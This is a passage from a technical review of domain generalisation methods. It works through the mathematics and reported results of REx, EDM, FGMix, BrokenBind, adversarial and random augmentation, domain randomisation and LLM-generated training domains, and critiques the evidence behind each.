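Equal losses are a sensible goal only if the domains are equally hard. If one hospital's scans are blurrier, a model can equalise the losses by doing worse on the clear scans. The REx paper acknowledges this weakness, and REx did poorly on simulated tasks where the amount of noise varied. The paper also proves that equalising the losses identifies the true causes of the label in a linear model if the causes are among the inputs and the noise is constant. However, the theorem needs domains that set each input variable to three different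 values, so ten variables require 30 such settings.

### Negative probabilities

A weighted sum of domain losses may not be the loss on any possible domain. If night-time photos make up 10% of one domain and 40% of another, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a mixture with −5% night-time photos. Mathematicians call this kind of mixture a quasiprobability distribution, and nobody can draw examples from it.

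In the coloured-digit task, the extrapolated domain is a valid distribution because both sources contain every combination of colour and label, so the weights only change how common each combination is. In PACS, the sources do not overlap because a photo is never a cartoon. Weights of 1.5 on cartoons and −0.5 on photos would therefore describe a domain that is 150% cartoons and −50% photos. Any negative weight on sources that do not overlap produces negative probabilities like this. Extrapolating distributions therefore can't supply new training images for PACS, although REx can still use the weights to penalise unequal losses.

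### The cost of guarding against every combination

Rosenfeld and colleagues also ask how much harder extrapolation is than interpolation in their repeated game between a learner and an opponent. When the opponent chooses mixtures of the training domains, the learner's regret over $T$ rounds grows at least as fast as $\log T$, and ERM achieves this rate.

Negative weights make the game harder because subtracting one bowl-shaped loss from another may not leave a bowl. Take a model with a single parameter $b$ and two source losses, $b^2$ and $b^4+\tfrac12b^2$. Weights of 2 and −1 give

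$$2b^2-\left(b^4+\tfrac12b^2\right)=\tfrac32b^2-b^4$$

This has a local minimum at $b=0$, rises until $b\approx0.87$ and then falls without limit. Gradient descent could settle at the local minimum even though much lower values exist elsewhere.

If the opponent can respond to each of the learner's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. If the opponent has to fix all its choices in advance, guaranteeing this is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof shows that an efficient learner could also approximate the size of the largest set of nodes in a network that have no connections to each other, a problem known to be hard.

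Even with unlimited computing power, regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt T$. A noisy version of ERM, which adds a random term to the total loss before minimising it, matches this rate. ERM or its noisy version is therefore minimax-optimal in both games, meaning no method has a better worst-case growth rate. Ignoring constants, the average regret after 10,000 rounds would be about 0.0009 with mixtures and 0.01 with negative weights.

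These results assume strongly convex losses and an opponent who may use any allowed weights. They do not rule out that a particular extrapolation helps on a particular target, as REx does on coloured digits. Rosenfeld and colleagues leave open whether reweighted losses are the right model of extrapolation.

### Extrapolating styles with EDM

Working with styles avoids negative probabilities, because an image with a negative average value in some colour channel is still a valid input once the data are centred around zero. *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization* (Cao and Chen, 2024) uses this in a method called EDM. MixStyle takes its statistics from single images inside the network, whereas EDM computes one mean $\mu_n$ and one variance $\sigma_n^2$ per channel for each source domain $D_n$, using the pixels of all that domain's images in the batch. It smooths these values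 over successive batches with a moving average.

EDM then draws weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one. Used directly, they would blend all the domains at once, giving styles inside the hull. EDM first reverses the blend. It treats each source as a mix of the other sources and an unknown domain $D_n^E$, and solves for the unknown:

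$$D_n=\lambda_nD_n^E+\sum_{i\ne n}\lambda_iD_i\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_n^E=\frac1{\lambda_n}D_n-\sum_{i\ne n}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}D_i$$

The new weights still sum to one, but all except the first are negative.

Suppose that photos, paintings and cartoons have means of 4, 2 and 0 in one channel and a variance of 1 each. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the extrapolated version of photos has weights of 2, −0.5 and −0.5. Its mean is $2\times4-0.5\times2-0.5\times0=7$, and EDM computes its variance as

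$$2^2\times1+0.5^2\times1+0.5^2\times1=4.5$$

If paintings and cartoons also get a weight of 0.5 in their own reversed mixes, their extrapolated means are 2 and −3, with the same variance.

Next, EDM blends the three extrapolated domains with new Dirichlet weights. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a mean of 5.5, outside the sources' range of 0 to 4, and a standard deviation of about 1.72. Equal weights give a mean of 2, so the second mix can produce styles inside or outside the sources' range.

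Finally, EDM normalises a real image with its own domain's statistics and then applies the new statistics, much as MixStyle does. A photo pixel with a value of 5 is one standard deviation above the photo mean, so it becomes $5.5+1.72=7.22$. The image keeps its class label and gets a new domain label.

The size of the step depends heavily on $\lambda_n$. At 0.5, the source has a weight of 2, but at 0.05 it has a weight of 20 and the other weights sum to −19.

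### A weighted sum or a mixture?

The variance of 4.5 comes from treating each domain as an independent Gaussian variable and adding the variables up. Cao and Chen write the blend as $\sum_n\lambda_nD_n$, which usually denotes a mixture of distributions, but a mixture has a different variance. In the example, an ordinary blend with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has a variance of 3.75 as a mixture, because it combines domains with different means. EDM's formula gives

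$$0.5^2+0.25^2+0.25^2=0.375$$

which is a tenth of that. This corresponds to averaging the pixels of three unrelated images, which washes out their contrast.

Reversing the mix raises the contrast instead, but by too much. Blending the extrapolated photo domain back with paintings and cartoons should return the original variance of 1, but gives $0.25\times4.5+0.125=1.25$. To return 1, the extrapolated domain would need a variance of 3.5 rather than 4.5. This happens because EDM adds the other domains' variances when it subtracts those domains, instead of removing the variance they contributed.

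EDM's extrapolated styles have means outside the hull, but they also tend to have stronger contrast than its interpolated styles. Either difference could explain a change in accuracy in the experiments.

### Do the generated domains satisfy the bound?

Cao and Chen motivate EDM with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee for a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. For $N$ domains with $M_n$ examples each, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error on new domains is at most the average training error plus

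$$\sqrt{\frac{L_0W_0+\ln(N/\delta)}{2(N-1)}}+\frac1N\sum_n\sqrt{\frac{L_nW_n+\ln(NM_n/\delta)}{2(M_n-1)}}$$

$W_0$ and $W_n$ are Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. They compare what the learner assumed before training with what it learned. The $L$ terms are constants. Adding examples per domain shrinks only the second part, so shrinking the first requires more domains.

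Even if $W_0=0$, the first part of the bound is about 1.01 for three domains and $\delta=0.05$, so the bound doesn't limit an error rate, which can't exceed 1. With 1,000 domains, the first part would be about 0.07. Like blends, EDM's generated domains don't count towards the 1,000, because the theorem assumes independent draws and EDM computes all of its domains from the same three sets of statistics.

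Cao and Chen also argue that more domains bring the sources closer to the target. They replace $W_0$ with the radius of a region around the target and cite a theorem in which this radius shrinks as the number of samples grows. However, they assume that this replacement is valid, and the theorem applies to samples from the true distribution. The bound therefore supports collecting more domains, but the support for EDM's synthetic domains comes from the experiments.

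### What extrapolation adds in the experiments

Cao and Chen tested EDM on a ResNet-18 backbone with four learners: ERM; mixup; DANN, which trains features that hide an image's domain; and SAGM, which seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss. They also ran each learner with interpolated domains only, so the table separates the effect of interpolation from that of extrapolation. The last column in each half includes both.

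| Learner | PACS, plain | With interpolation | With extrapolation too | OfficeHome, plain | With interpolation | With extrapolation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.75% | 84.48% | 84.84% | 63.54% | 63.83% | 64.56% |
| DANN | 83.57% | 84.33% | 85.06% | 62.57% | 63.24% | 63.98% |
| Mixup | 82.26% | 83.50% | 85.07% | 64.33% | 65.06% | 65.10% |
| SAGM | 84.20% | 84.45% | 85.08% | 64.73% | 64.91% | 65.04% |

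Interpolation raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 points on PACS and 0.5 on OfficeHome. Extrapolation added another 0.8 points on PACS and 0.4 on OfficeHome. It helped in all eight comparisons, but the gain ranged from 0.04 to 1.57 points, and the table gives no error bars. The eight results also aren't independent, since the learners share the same data and augmentation. On DomainNet, where there was no interpolation-only run, EDM added between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

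The abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.73 points, which comes from one learner, DANN, on one target, sketches, where accuracy rose from 76.99% to 82.72%. Interpolation alone reached 81.57%, so extrapolation contributed 1.15 points. For ERM on sketches, interpolation raised accuracy from 76.94% to 81.09%, and extrapolation added only 0.15 points. This is surprising if extrapolation is meant to reach distant domains, since sketches look the least like the other three domains. The Mixup results are more consistent with that purpose, since extrapolation contributed 3 of the 4.5 points gained on sketches. On paintings, adding extrapolation to ERM reduced accuracy from 83.25% to 82.32%.

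Cao and Chen also tried an open-set task, in which the target includes classes that never occur in training. They added EDM to DAML, a method designed for such tasks. On PACS, interpolation alone raised accuracy from 65.49% to 69.22%, and adding extrapolation raised it to 70.78%. The H-score, which balances accuracy on known and unknown classes, barely changed with interpolation alone (51.88% to 51.83%) but rose to 54.12% when extrapolation was added.

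The results suggest a small benefit from extrapolation, but they don't show that it comes from leaving the hull of the training domains. MixStyle worked better when the style changes were larger, and EDM's extrapolation usually changes styles more than its interpolation does. A useful control would apply changes of the same size in random directions.

### Extrapolating the features of single images

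FGMix, the method in *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization*, combines the features of individual images. It takes one image from each source domain, all of the same class, and encodes each as a feature vector $z_i$. It then trains the classifier to assign their shared label to the weighted sum $\sum_i\tilde a_iz_i$.

The weights depend on the classifier's gradients. Each image's gradient indicates how the classifier would have to change to recognise that image better. If changing it for a photo of a dog would also help with a painting and a cartoon of a dog, the photo probably contains features of dogs that all the domains share. A small network scores how compatible each pair of gradients is, and adding up an image's scores gives its total $s_i$. FGMix turns these totals into positive weights $a_i$, then stretches them with a scale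 $c$:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_je^{s_j}},\qquad \tilde a_i=c\,a_i-\frac{c-1}{K}$$

The second step multiplies each weight's distance from $1/K$ by $c$, which keeps the sum at one. With three domains and $c=3$, weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 become about −0.37, 1.13 and 0.23, which is an extrapolation because one weight is negative. Weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35 become about 0.08, 0.53 and 0.38, which is still an interpolation. With $c=2.5$, this rule has the same effect on the means as EDM's two mixes in the photo example, but FGMix chooses its weights from the gradients instead of at random.

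FGMix learns both the scoring network and $c$. It favours weights that keep the loss on the blended codes stable when the classifier changes slightly. It also trains a second network to distinguish the blended codes from samples of a Gaussian distribution fitted to the source codes, and penalises blends that are easy to distinguish from those samples. This penalty discourages extreme codes but also pulls the blends back towards the sources.

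The paper adds these components one at a time, using ResNet-50 and five runs per setting. TerraIncognita is the collection of wildlife photos. The ± values show the variation between runs.

| Version | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Random interpolation | 84.7 ± 0.7% | 47.5 ± 1.1% |
| Weights from feature similarity | 85.2 ± 0.5% | 47.9 ± 0.9% |
| Weights from gradient similarity | 85.6 ± 0.2% | 48.1 ± 1.1% |
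| Extrapolation added, with $c=3$ | 86.0 ± 1.1% | 48.8 ± 1.7% |
| Learned scores and $c$ | 86.7 ± 1.7% | 49.2 ± 2.2% |
| Full FGMix | 86.8 ± 1.2% | 49.2 ± 1.4% |

Extrapolation added 0.4 points on PACS and 0.7 on TerraIncognita, both less than the variation between runs. It also increased that variation, especially on PACS, where it rose from 0.2 to 1.1 points. The full method beat ERM on all five datasets in the main comparison, by 0.6 to 3.1 points, but the steps in the table show that much of this gain did not come from extrapolation. When sketches were the target, only about 22.5% of the blends were extrapolations. The paper names the large variance as FGMix's main limitation and attributes it to having no way to steer extrapolation towards the target.

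### When other data supply the weights

*BrokenBind* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can steer the extrapolation because its task provides more information than domain generalisation allows. The task is to match types of data that never occur together in one dataset. For example, one dataset has videos with sound, another has videos with text, and the aim is to find the text that goes with a sound in the first dataset. Pretrained encoders turn each item into a list of numbers called an embedding.

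The shared videos determine the weights. Suppose the embedding of a video in the first dataset equals 1.5 times that of video A minus 0.5 times that of video B, both from the second dataset. *BrokenBind* then estimates the missing text embedding as 1.5 times A's text minus 0.5 times B's text. With $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the video embeddings in the two datasets and $T_2$ for the known text embeddings, the estimate is

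$$\tilde T_1=V_1V_2^{+}T_2$$

where $V_2^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the best-fitting weights. The calculation assumes that text relates to video in the same way in both datasets. The method also makes a second estimate by a different route and trains the encoders to make the two agree.

One test measured how well models retrieved text from sound, using mean average precision. The pretrained model ImageBind scored 11.4%, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 12.4%, and *BrokenBind* reached 35.3%. Removing the extrapolation hurt performance more than removing any other single component. These gains are far larger than those of EDM or FGMix, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. *BrokenBind* can compute where to extrapolate because it has videos from the dataset that lacks text, whereas a model trained for an unseen domain has no comparable data.

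### How far negative weights can reach

Negative weights take these methods outside the hull, but they can't change a value that all the sources share, such as line thickness in the earlier worked example. This applies to the losses in REx, the means in EDM and the codes in FGMix. FGMix can extrapolate in more directions than a method that combines whole domains, because each set of three images spans its own plane. Across many sets, it can use all the ways individual training images differ.

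Two methods can go beyond the affine span. *BrokenBind* doesn't require weights that sum to one, so weights that sum to 1.2 turn a shared value of 5 into 6, but a shared value of zero stays zero. Huang and colleagues write that enough examples can cover the whole feature space, which is true only if the examples' embeddings already vary in every direction. EDM can change a contrast that all the sources share, because it squares the weights when it computes the variance, and the squares don't sum to one.

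Changing the contrast may help if the target has unusually strong or weak colours, but it doesn't turn a photo into a line drawing. EDM applies the same rescaling to every pixel in a colour channel, so edges stay where they are and lines keep their thickness. Changing either requires a transformation that does more than rescale colour values.

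## Adversarial and random transformations

Editing the training images directly can change line thickness, or anything else the source domains have in common. Pixels can take any values, so images can be changed in many new directions, but most of these are useless or destroy the label. Adversarial methods use a model's gradients to choose a direction that makes images harder for that model. Random methods draw a transformation from a handwritten list. Neither approach needs images from outside the source domains.

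### Following the loss uphill

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from a single source domain and train for the worst distribution near it. In practice, they edit one image at a time. Given an image $x_0$ with label $y$, they look for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\ell(f(x),y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z(x)-z(x_0)\rVert^2$$

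Here $z(x)$ is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. The first term favours images the model gets wrong. The second penalises changes to the features, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty. Volpi and colleagues measure distance in features instead of pixels because a change such as colouring a grey image alters many pixels but little content.

Training alternates between two phases. In the digit experiment, the model first trains for 100 steps. The algorithm then copies a sample of images, edits each copy with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the formula, and adds the copies to the training set with their original labels.

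The linear model from the earlier worked example shows what one round does. Its score includes 0.4 times line thickness, which is zero in every source image. Suppose the model also has a shape feature with a weight of 2, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and editing pixels can change both features freely. An image of the positive class with a shape value of 1 then has a score of 2. With $\gamma=2$, the best edit lowers shape to 0.84 and thickness to −0.03. The edited image is the first training image with nonzero thickness, so it is the first to affect the thickness weight. Because its thickness is negative, a smaller weight would raise the score, so gradient descent starts to reduce the weight from 0.4.

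With $\gamma=1$, the best edit moves thickness to −0.31, but it also moves shape to −0.53, which indicates the other class. The method keeps the old label without checking whether it still fits the image.

In both cases, shape moves five times as far as thickness because its weight is five times as large. An adversarial step therefore changes the features that the model relies on, which may not be the ones that vary between domains. If the thickness weight were zero, the step would not change thickness. That is harmless in a linear model, but a deep network's gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Slightly thicker lines might not affect a network's output, while very thick ones still cause it to fail.

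The number of directions is limited too. For a standard classifier, the gradient with respect to the last-layer features is

$$\nabla_z\ell=\sum_j p_j\,(w_j-w_y)$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $w_j$ is that class's list of weights. With ten classes of digits, these gradients span at most nine dimensions at any moment, though the directions change as the model trains.

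Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 digits from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on four other collections. Their method beat ERM on the three that look least like MNIST, for every $\gamma$ they tried, but reduced accuracy on the fourth, USPS, which is very similar to MNIST. The best $\gamma$ depends on how far the target domain is from the training domain, which is not known in advance, so they also trained seven models with different values and used whichever was most confident about each test image. On simulated street scenes, the method helped most consistently when the training images showed only night-time.

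They also show that for large $\gamma$ the method roughly adds a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the features. Some of the benefit may therefore come from regularisation rather than from covering new domains.

### Moving away from the known domains

With several source domains, a second classifier can learn to recognise the domain. CrossGrad, from Shankar, Piratla and colleagues (2018), *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training*, edits each image to raise this classifier's loss $J_d$:

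$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\nabla_xJ_d(x,d)$$

The label classifier then trains on both $x$ and $x'$ with the same label. To keep the domain classifier from relying on class information, CrossGrad also trains it on images edited to raise the label classifier's loss.

Making an image's domain harder to recognise doesn't necessarily produce a new domain. The easiest way to make a digit rotated by 30° look less like its own domain may be to make it look like one rotated by 15° or 45°. Shankar and colleagues' results on rotated digits fit this explanation. They compared CrossGrad with ordinary adversarial training, which follows the gradient of the label loss. CrossGrad did at least as well at the four middle angles but worse at the two ends, 0° (88.3% against 89.7%) and 75° (91.4% against 92.1%). They conclude that the domain gradient does not point outside the training domains. Their theory assumes that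 those domains already span the hidden factors that vary.

They also measured how the benefit varied with the number of real domains, using recordings of spoken commands in which each speaker is a domain. CrossGrad added 2.3 points with 40 training speakers and 0.9 with 100. With 1,000 speakers, it scored 0.4 points below the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. Going from 40 to 100 speakers raised the baseline from 62.2% to 72.6%, over four times CrossGrad's gain with 40 speakers, although more speakers also meant more recordings.

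A generator can make larger changes than a single gradient step. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, train a generator $G$ that takes an image and the number of a new domain. Their method, L2A-OT, minimises

$$-\lambda_1\big(L_{\text{novel}}+L_{\text{diverse}}\big)+\lambda_2L_{\text{cycle}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{class}}$$

$L_{\text{novel}}$ is the distance between the generated images and their source domain, and $L_{\text{diverse}}$ is the distance between the new domains. The other two terms discourage changes to the images' content. $L_{\text{cycle}}$ penalises any difference between the original image and the generated image after it is converted back to the original domain. $L_{\text{class}}$ penalises images that a pretrained classifier no longer assigns to the right class.

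In each update, L2A-OT takes a batch from every source domain, translates each batch into a different new domain and adjusts the generator by one step. It then trains the main classifier for one step, with equal weight on real and generated images. The distances use features from a fixed network trained to tell the source domains apart, so the generator is not rewarded for changes that do not alter those features.

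On four digit collections, L2A-OT raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 78.1%, and the gain depended on both halves of its objective. A generator that only translated images between the existing domains reached 73.8%, so extra images alone barely helped. L2A-OT without its two content terms reached 73.9%.

L2A-OT raised accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 82.8%. MixStyle matched this improvement with the same backbone and no generator. The PACS images from L2A-OT differ from the originals mainly in contrast and colour, which MixStyle also changes, so the generator may have added little beyond a change of style.

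### Random convolutions

A person can instead set the directions in advance by choosing the operations. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) uses convolutions, which replace each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. The weights are random but the same across the whole image.

A random convolution can change line thickness even if every source image has lines of the same width. Suppose a row of pixels crosses a thin line and has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If the convolution's weights are 0.5 for the left neighbour, 1 for the pixel itself and −0.3 for the right neighbour, the row becomes 0, −0.3, 1, 0.5, 0, and the line covers three pixels instead of one. Other weights produce new colours and textures.

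Shapes much larger than the neighbourhood keep their outlines, so a dog still looks like a dog. The main setting to choose by hand is the size of the neighbourhood. A one-pixel neighbourhood allows only recolouring, while a large one can blur small objects beyond recognition. The method cannot rotate an object or give it a new background, whatever the weights. It is also unsuitable where texture determines the label, as with diseased leaves.

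### How strong can ordinary transformations be?

Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues tested stronger versions of standard augmentation in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023). The algorithm first makes weak changes to each image, namely a flip, a crop and a slight shift in colour. It then applies one of 14 operations, chosen with equal probability, at a random strength. The operations include shearing, shifting and rotating the image and changing its contrast, brightness or sharpness.

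This procedure comes from TrivialAugment, a method designed for test data that resemble the training data. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues widened its ranges. They raised the largest shift from 32 pixels to 224, which moves an image of the usual width completely out of the frame, and the limits for contrast, colour and sharpness from 1 to 10. Rotations already went up to 135° in either direction. With these ranges, about one image in 14 loses more than half its area but keeps its label.

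To remove the worst cases, they compare the strongly altered version of each image with the weakly altered one. Two copies of a classifier judge both versions. The student is the current classifier, and the teacher is a slow-moving average of its past weights. Each version gets a reward of

$$R=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{student}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

where the two $L$ terms are the classifiers' losses. The algorithm trains on the strong version if its reward is at least as high as the weak version's. This favours images that are difficult for the student but that the more stable teacher still recognises.

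For example, with $\lambda=0.8$, a weak version with a loss of 0.3 for both classifiers gets a reward of −0.18. The algorithm accepts a strong version with a student loss of 1.5 and a teacher loss of 0.4, which gets −0.02, but rejects one with losses of 2.5 and 2.2, which gets −1.26. With $\lambda=0.2$, it would accept both strong versions. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using held-out source data, and 0.8 worked best on PACS and VLCS.

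They tried classifiers that predict the class and classifiers that predict the domain. The table shows accuracy on unseen domains with ResNet-50.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak changes only (ERM) | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| TrivialAugment's ranges | 85.5% | 78.6% | 68.0% | 47.8% | 43.8% | 64.7% |
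| Wider ranges | 85.6% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 48.3% | 43.7% | 65.0% |
| Wider, rejection by domain | 86.1% | 78.9% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 43.7% | 65.2% |
| Wider, rejection by class | 86.1% | 78.6% | 68.3% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| Rejection by class, averaged weights | 88.4% | 78.8% | 70.4% | 51.1% | 46.4% | 67.0% |

Widening the ranges added 0.3 points on average, and rejection added another 0.2. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The last row has a much larger gain, but it uses the teacher as the final classifier. Averaging weights often helps by itself, and no version in the comparison averages weights without strong augmentation or rejection. The 67.0% is therefore not evidence that rejecting extreme images adds two or three points.

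The average also hides differences between domains. With rejection by domain, accuracy on PACS sketches rose from 76.6% to 81.5%, while accuracy on photos fell from 97.4% to 96.3%. On DomainNet, none of the random augmentations beat ERM without averaged weights.

Rejection helped more clearly on familiar domains, where widening the ranges reduced average accuracy from 84.4% to 84.0% and rejection raised it to 84.5%. On PACS, the algorithm chose the strong version between 45% and 63% of the time, depending on the target domain. A separate PACS test switched the network to a vision transformer. Random augmentation without rejection scored 83.8% in that test, below ERM's 85.0%. Rejection by domain reached 85.4% and rejection by class 84.3%, but results varied by about a percentage point between runs.

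One version of the reward favoured images whose domain was hard to recognise but whose class was still clear. It scored only 81.8% on PACS, below ERM, although it seems closest to the goal. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues suggest that the two losses are hard to balance because recognising the domain is so much easier than recognising the class.

These results show that a network can tolerate some unrecognisable images, and that going well beyond the usual ranges adds little accuracy on these datasets. They don't identify the strength at which images stop matching their labels, because the study compared only a few fixed sets of ranges, and even the widest produced mostly recognisable images.

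### Randomised simulators

Simulators allow changes that image editing can't easily make. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a robot's object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world might look like "just another variation" to the detector. The trained detector located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

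*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes the training objective as an average over factors that matter, $x$, and factors that do not, $e$:

$$\mathbb E_e\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\mid x,e}\big[\ell(f(o(x,e)),y)\big]$$

For example, $x$ could be an object's position, $e$ its texture and $o(x,e)$ the rendered image. The simulator provides the object's position, so the label stays correct however strange the texture looks. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that ordinary augmentation can only change the image after rendering. In a simulator, by contrast, moving a lamp also moves the shadows.

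Whether randomisation counts as extrapolation depends on the starting point. If the simulator originally had one fixed setting, randomising it creates domains outside the hull. But if friction ranges from 0.5 to 1.1 in training and the real value is 0.8, the trained model only has to interpolate. The person who set the range did the extrapolating by guessing which values might occur in reality.

That guess usually relies on real measurements. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes how engineers first calibrate the simulator against the physical system, so that the random variations can cover it. Even if each of 20 independent parameter ranges has a 95% chance of including the real value, the chance that all of them do is 36%. If the simulator leaves out an effect such as cable stretch, widening the existing ranges won't add it.

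*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) measured how reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, perform outside the range. The study used six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and varied physical properties such as length and mass. For one pendulum task, the normal range of lengths was 0.75 to 1.25, and the extreme values were 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5.

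The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested in the normal range. A2C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 76.6% on interpolation and 63.7% on extrapolation. PPO, another standard algorithm, scored 70.6% and 48.4%. The difficulty varied greatly by task. On extrapolation, A2C scored 93.6% at balancing a pole on a cart, but PPO scored only 10.4% with a one-legged hopping robot.

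The extrapolation score combines three tests, and two of them use agents trained on a single fixed setting. It therefore mixes the effect of testing agents outside a wide training range with the effect of training them on only one setting. Packer and colleagues also tested EPOpt, which trains on the episodes with the lowest rewards. EPOpt raised the extrapolation score to 59.3% when combined with PPO, but with A2C it mostly failed to learn the tasks.

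A year later, OpenAI widened the ranges automatically. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) made the randomised environments harder as training progressed, so nobody had to set their difficulty in advance. Their system, trained only in simulation, solved a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand. They report much better transfer to the real robot, and agents with memory appeared to adapt to their surroundings during the test. The simulator's designers still had to decide which properties could vary.

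### When small steps work better

Altering records of physical systems without a simulator is risky. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on fixed recordings of states, actions, rewards and next states. Suppose a robot's foot is on the ground in one record and in the air in another. Averaging the two records puts the foot slightly above the ground, where the ground should exert no force on it, but the averaged next state still includes half the effect of the ground's push.

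Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, show that the bound on such errors grows with the distance between the original and the altered records. Their method, BADA, finds a state's nearest neighbour $\tilde s$ and moves only part of the way towards it:

$$s^*=s+\alpha(\tilde s-s)$$

It changes the action, reward and next state by the same fraction $\alpha$, which is random and is at most the smaller of 0.2 and the distance between the two states.

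With 10% of the usual data on 12 datasets from three simulated robots, BADA raised the total score from 529.6 without augmentation to 620.8. Mixup between random pairs reduced it to 383.4. Adding random noise to the states gave 525.4 and random scaling gave 502.7, so neither of these ways of going beyond the data helped overall. Using all the data without augmentation gave 849.9.

BADA interpolates to improve performance on the same kind of data, so it does not test whether extrapolation helps in new domains. It does show that the safe size of an augmentation step depends on the data. Changing a photo's colours can leave its label correct, but slightly changing a robot's position can make the recorded next state wrong.

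### Does robustness carry over to other distortions?

An augmentation is more useful if it also protects against changes it doesn't include. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this with image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. They trained models with 512 combinations of nine basic operations and measured how similar each combination was to each corruption.

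To do this, they recorded how each transformation shifts a network's features on average, written $f$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption $c$ is the distance from its closest sampled transformation $a$:

$$\min_a\lVert f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\rVert$$

Smaller distances were associated with lower errors, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Sometimes the similarity was unexpected. Geometric augmentation included no blur, but it reduced errors on blurred images because overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. Colour changes did not reduce these errors.

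Mintun and colleagues then built ten new corruptions that were dissimilar to the standard ones but about equally hard for a model with ordinary augmentation. The table compares how much four schemes reduce error on ImageNet.

| Scheme | Reduction on standard corruptions | Reduction on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of operations) | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
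| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix (overlaid random operations) | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost almost nine tenths of its benefit, while AugMix, a broader scheme, lost less than half. Models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new corruptions were unlikely to be simply harder.

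Unlike the earlier evidence on style mixing, these results suggest that coverage explains robustness to corruptions better than regularisation does. They also support drawing from a wide range of operations. In one test, error on noisy images stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise, so a few similar examples were enough. Adding many dissimilar operations did little harm.

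*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions. This is compatible with the results of Mintun and colleagues, who found that every scheme they tested also beat the baseline on dissimilar corruptions, although the size of the improvement did not carry over. They therefore recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar distortions for the final test, as researchers already do with images.

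## New domains described by a language model and drawn by an image generator

With random augmentation and simulators, a person has to decide what may vary. A language model can instead list settings in which an object might appear, and an image generator can then draw the object in each of them. Li, Ren and colleagues built such a system to produce domains outside the hull of the existing ones without naming each one by hand. MixStyle and DSU can create new styles, but they cannot put a dog in a new place or change its pose.

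### From class names to images

The system starts from the names of the classes and works in four steps:

1. For each class, GPT-4 lists the most plausible settings in which that class might appear.
2. GPT-4 writes several image prompts for each setting.
3. Stable Diffusion 2 draws the images.
4. CLIP checks whether each image matches its class, and the system discards those that do not.

The new settings include cityscapes for PACS and fairy tales for VLCS. A CLIP filter removes distorted images and images without the right object, and the remaining images form one additional training domain. Filtering added about one point of accuracy.

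Li, Ren and colleagues ask GPT-4 for plausible settings because a strange one may be irrelevant to any real target. They query it separately for each class because few settings suit every class in a dataset. In PACS, for example, a single list would have to work for giraffes, guitars and houses. They also found that a fixed prompt, such as "an image of a dog in the domain of cityscapes", produces images that look too much alike. Class-specific settings with prompts written by GPT-4 worked best overall.

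One risk of this design is that the background can reveal the label. If the generated giraffes all stand on savannas and the guitars all lie on stages, a classifier can learn the background instead of the object. That would help little with sketches, most of which have no background.

### What the bound requires

The theoretical argument for this method adapts the earlier bound for independent domains. It replaces the unknown meta-distribution $\mu$ with a substitute $\mu'$, here the language model, from which one can draw any number of domains. This adds a term $\varepsilon$ to the bound, which limits how much the substitute can mislead:

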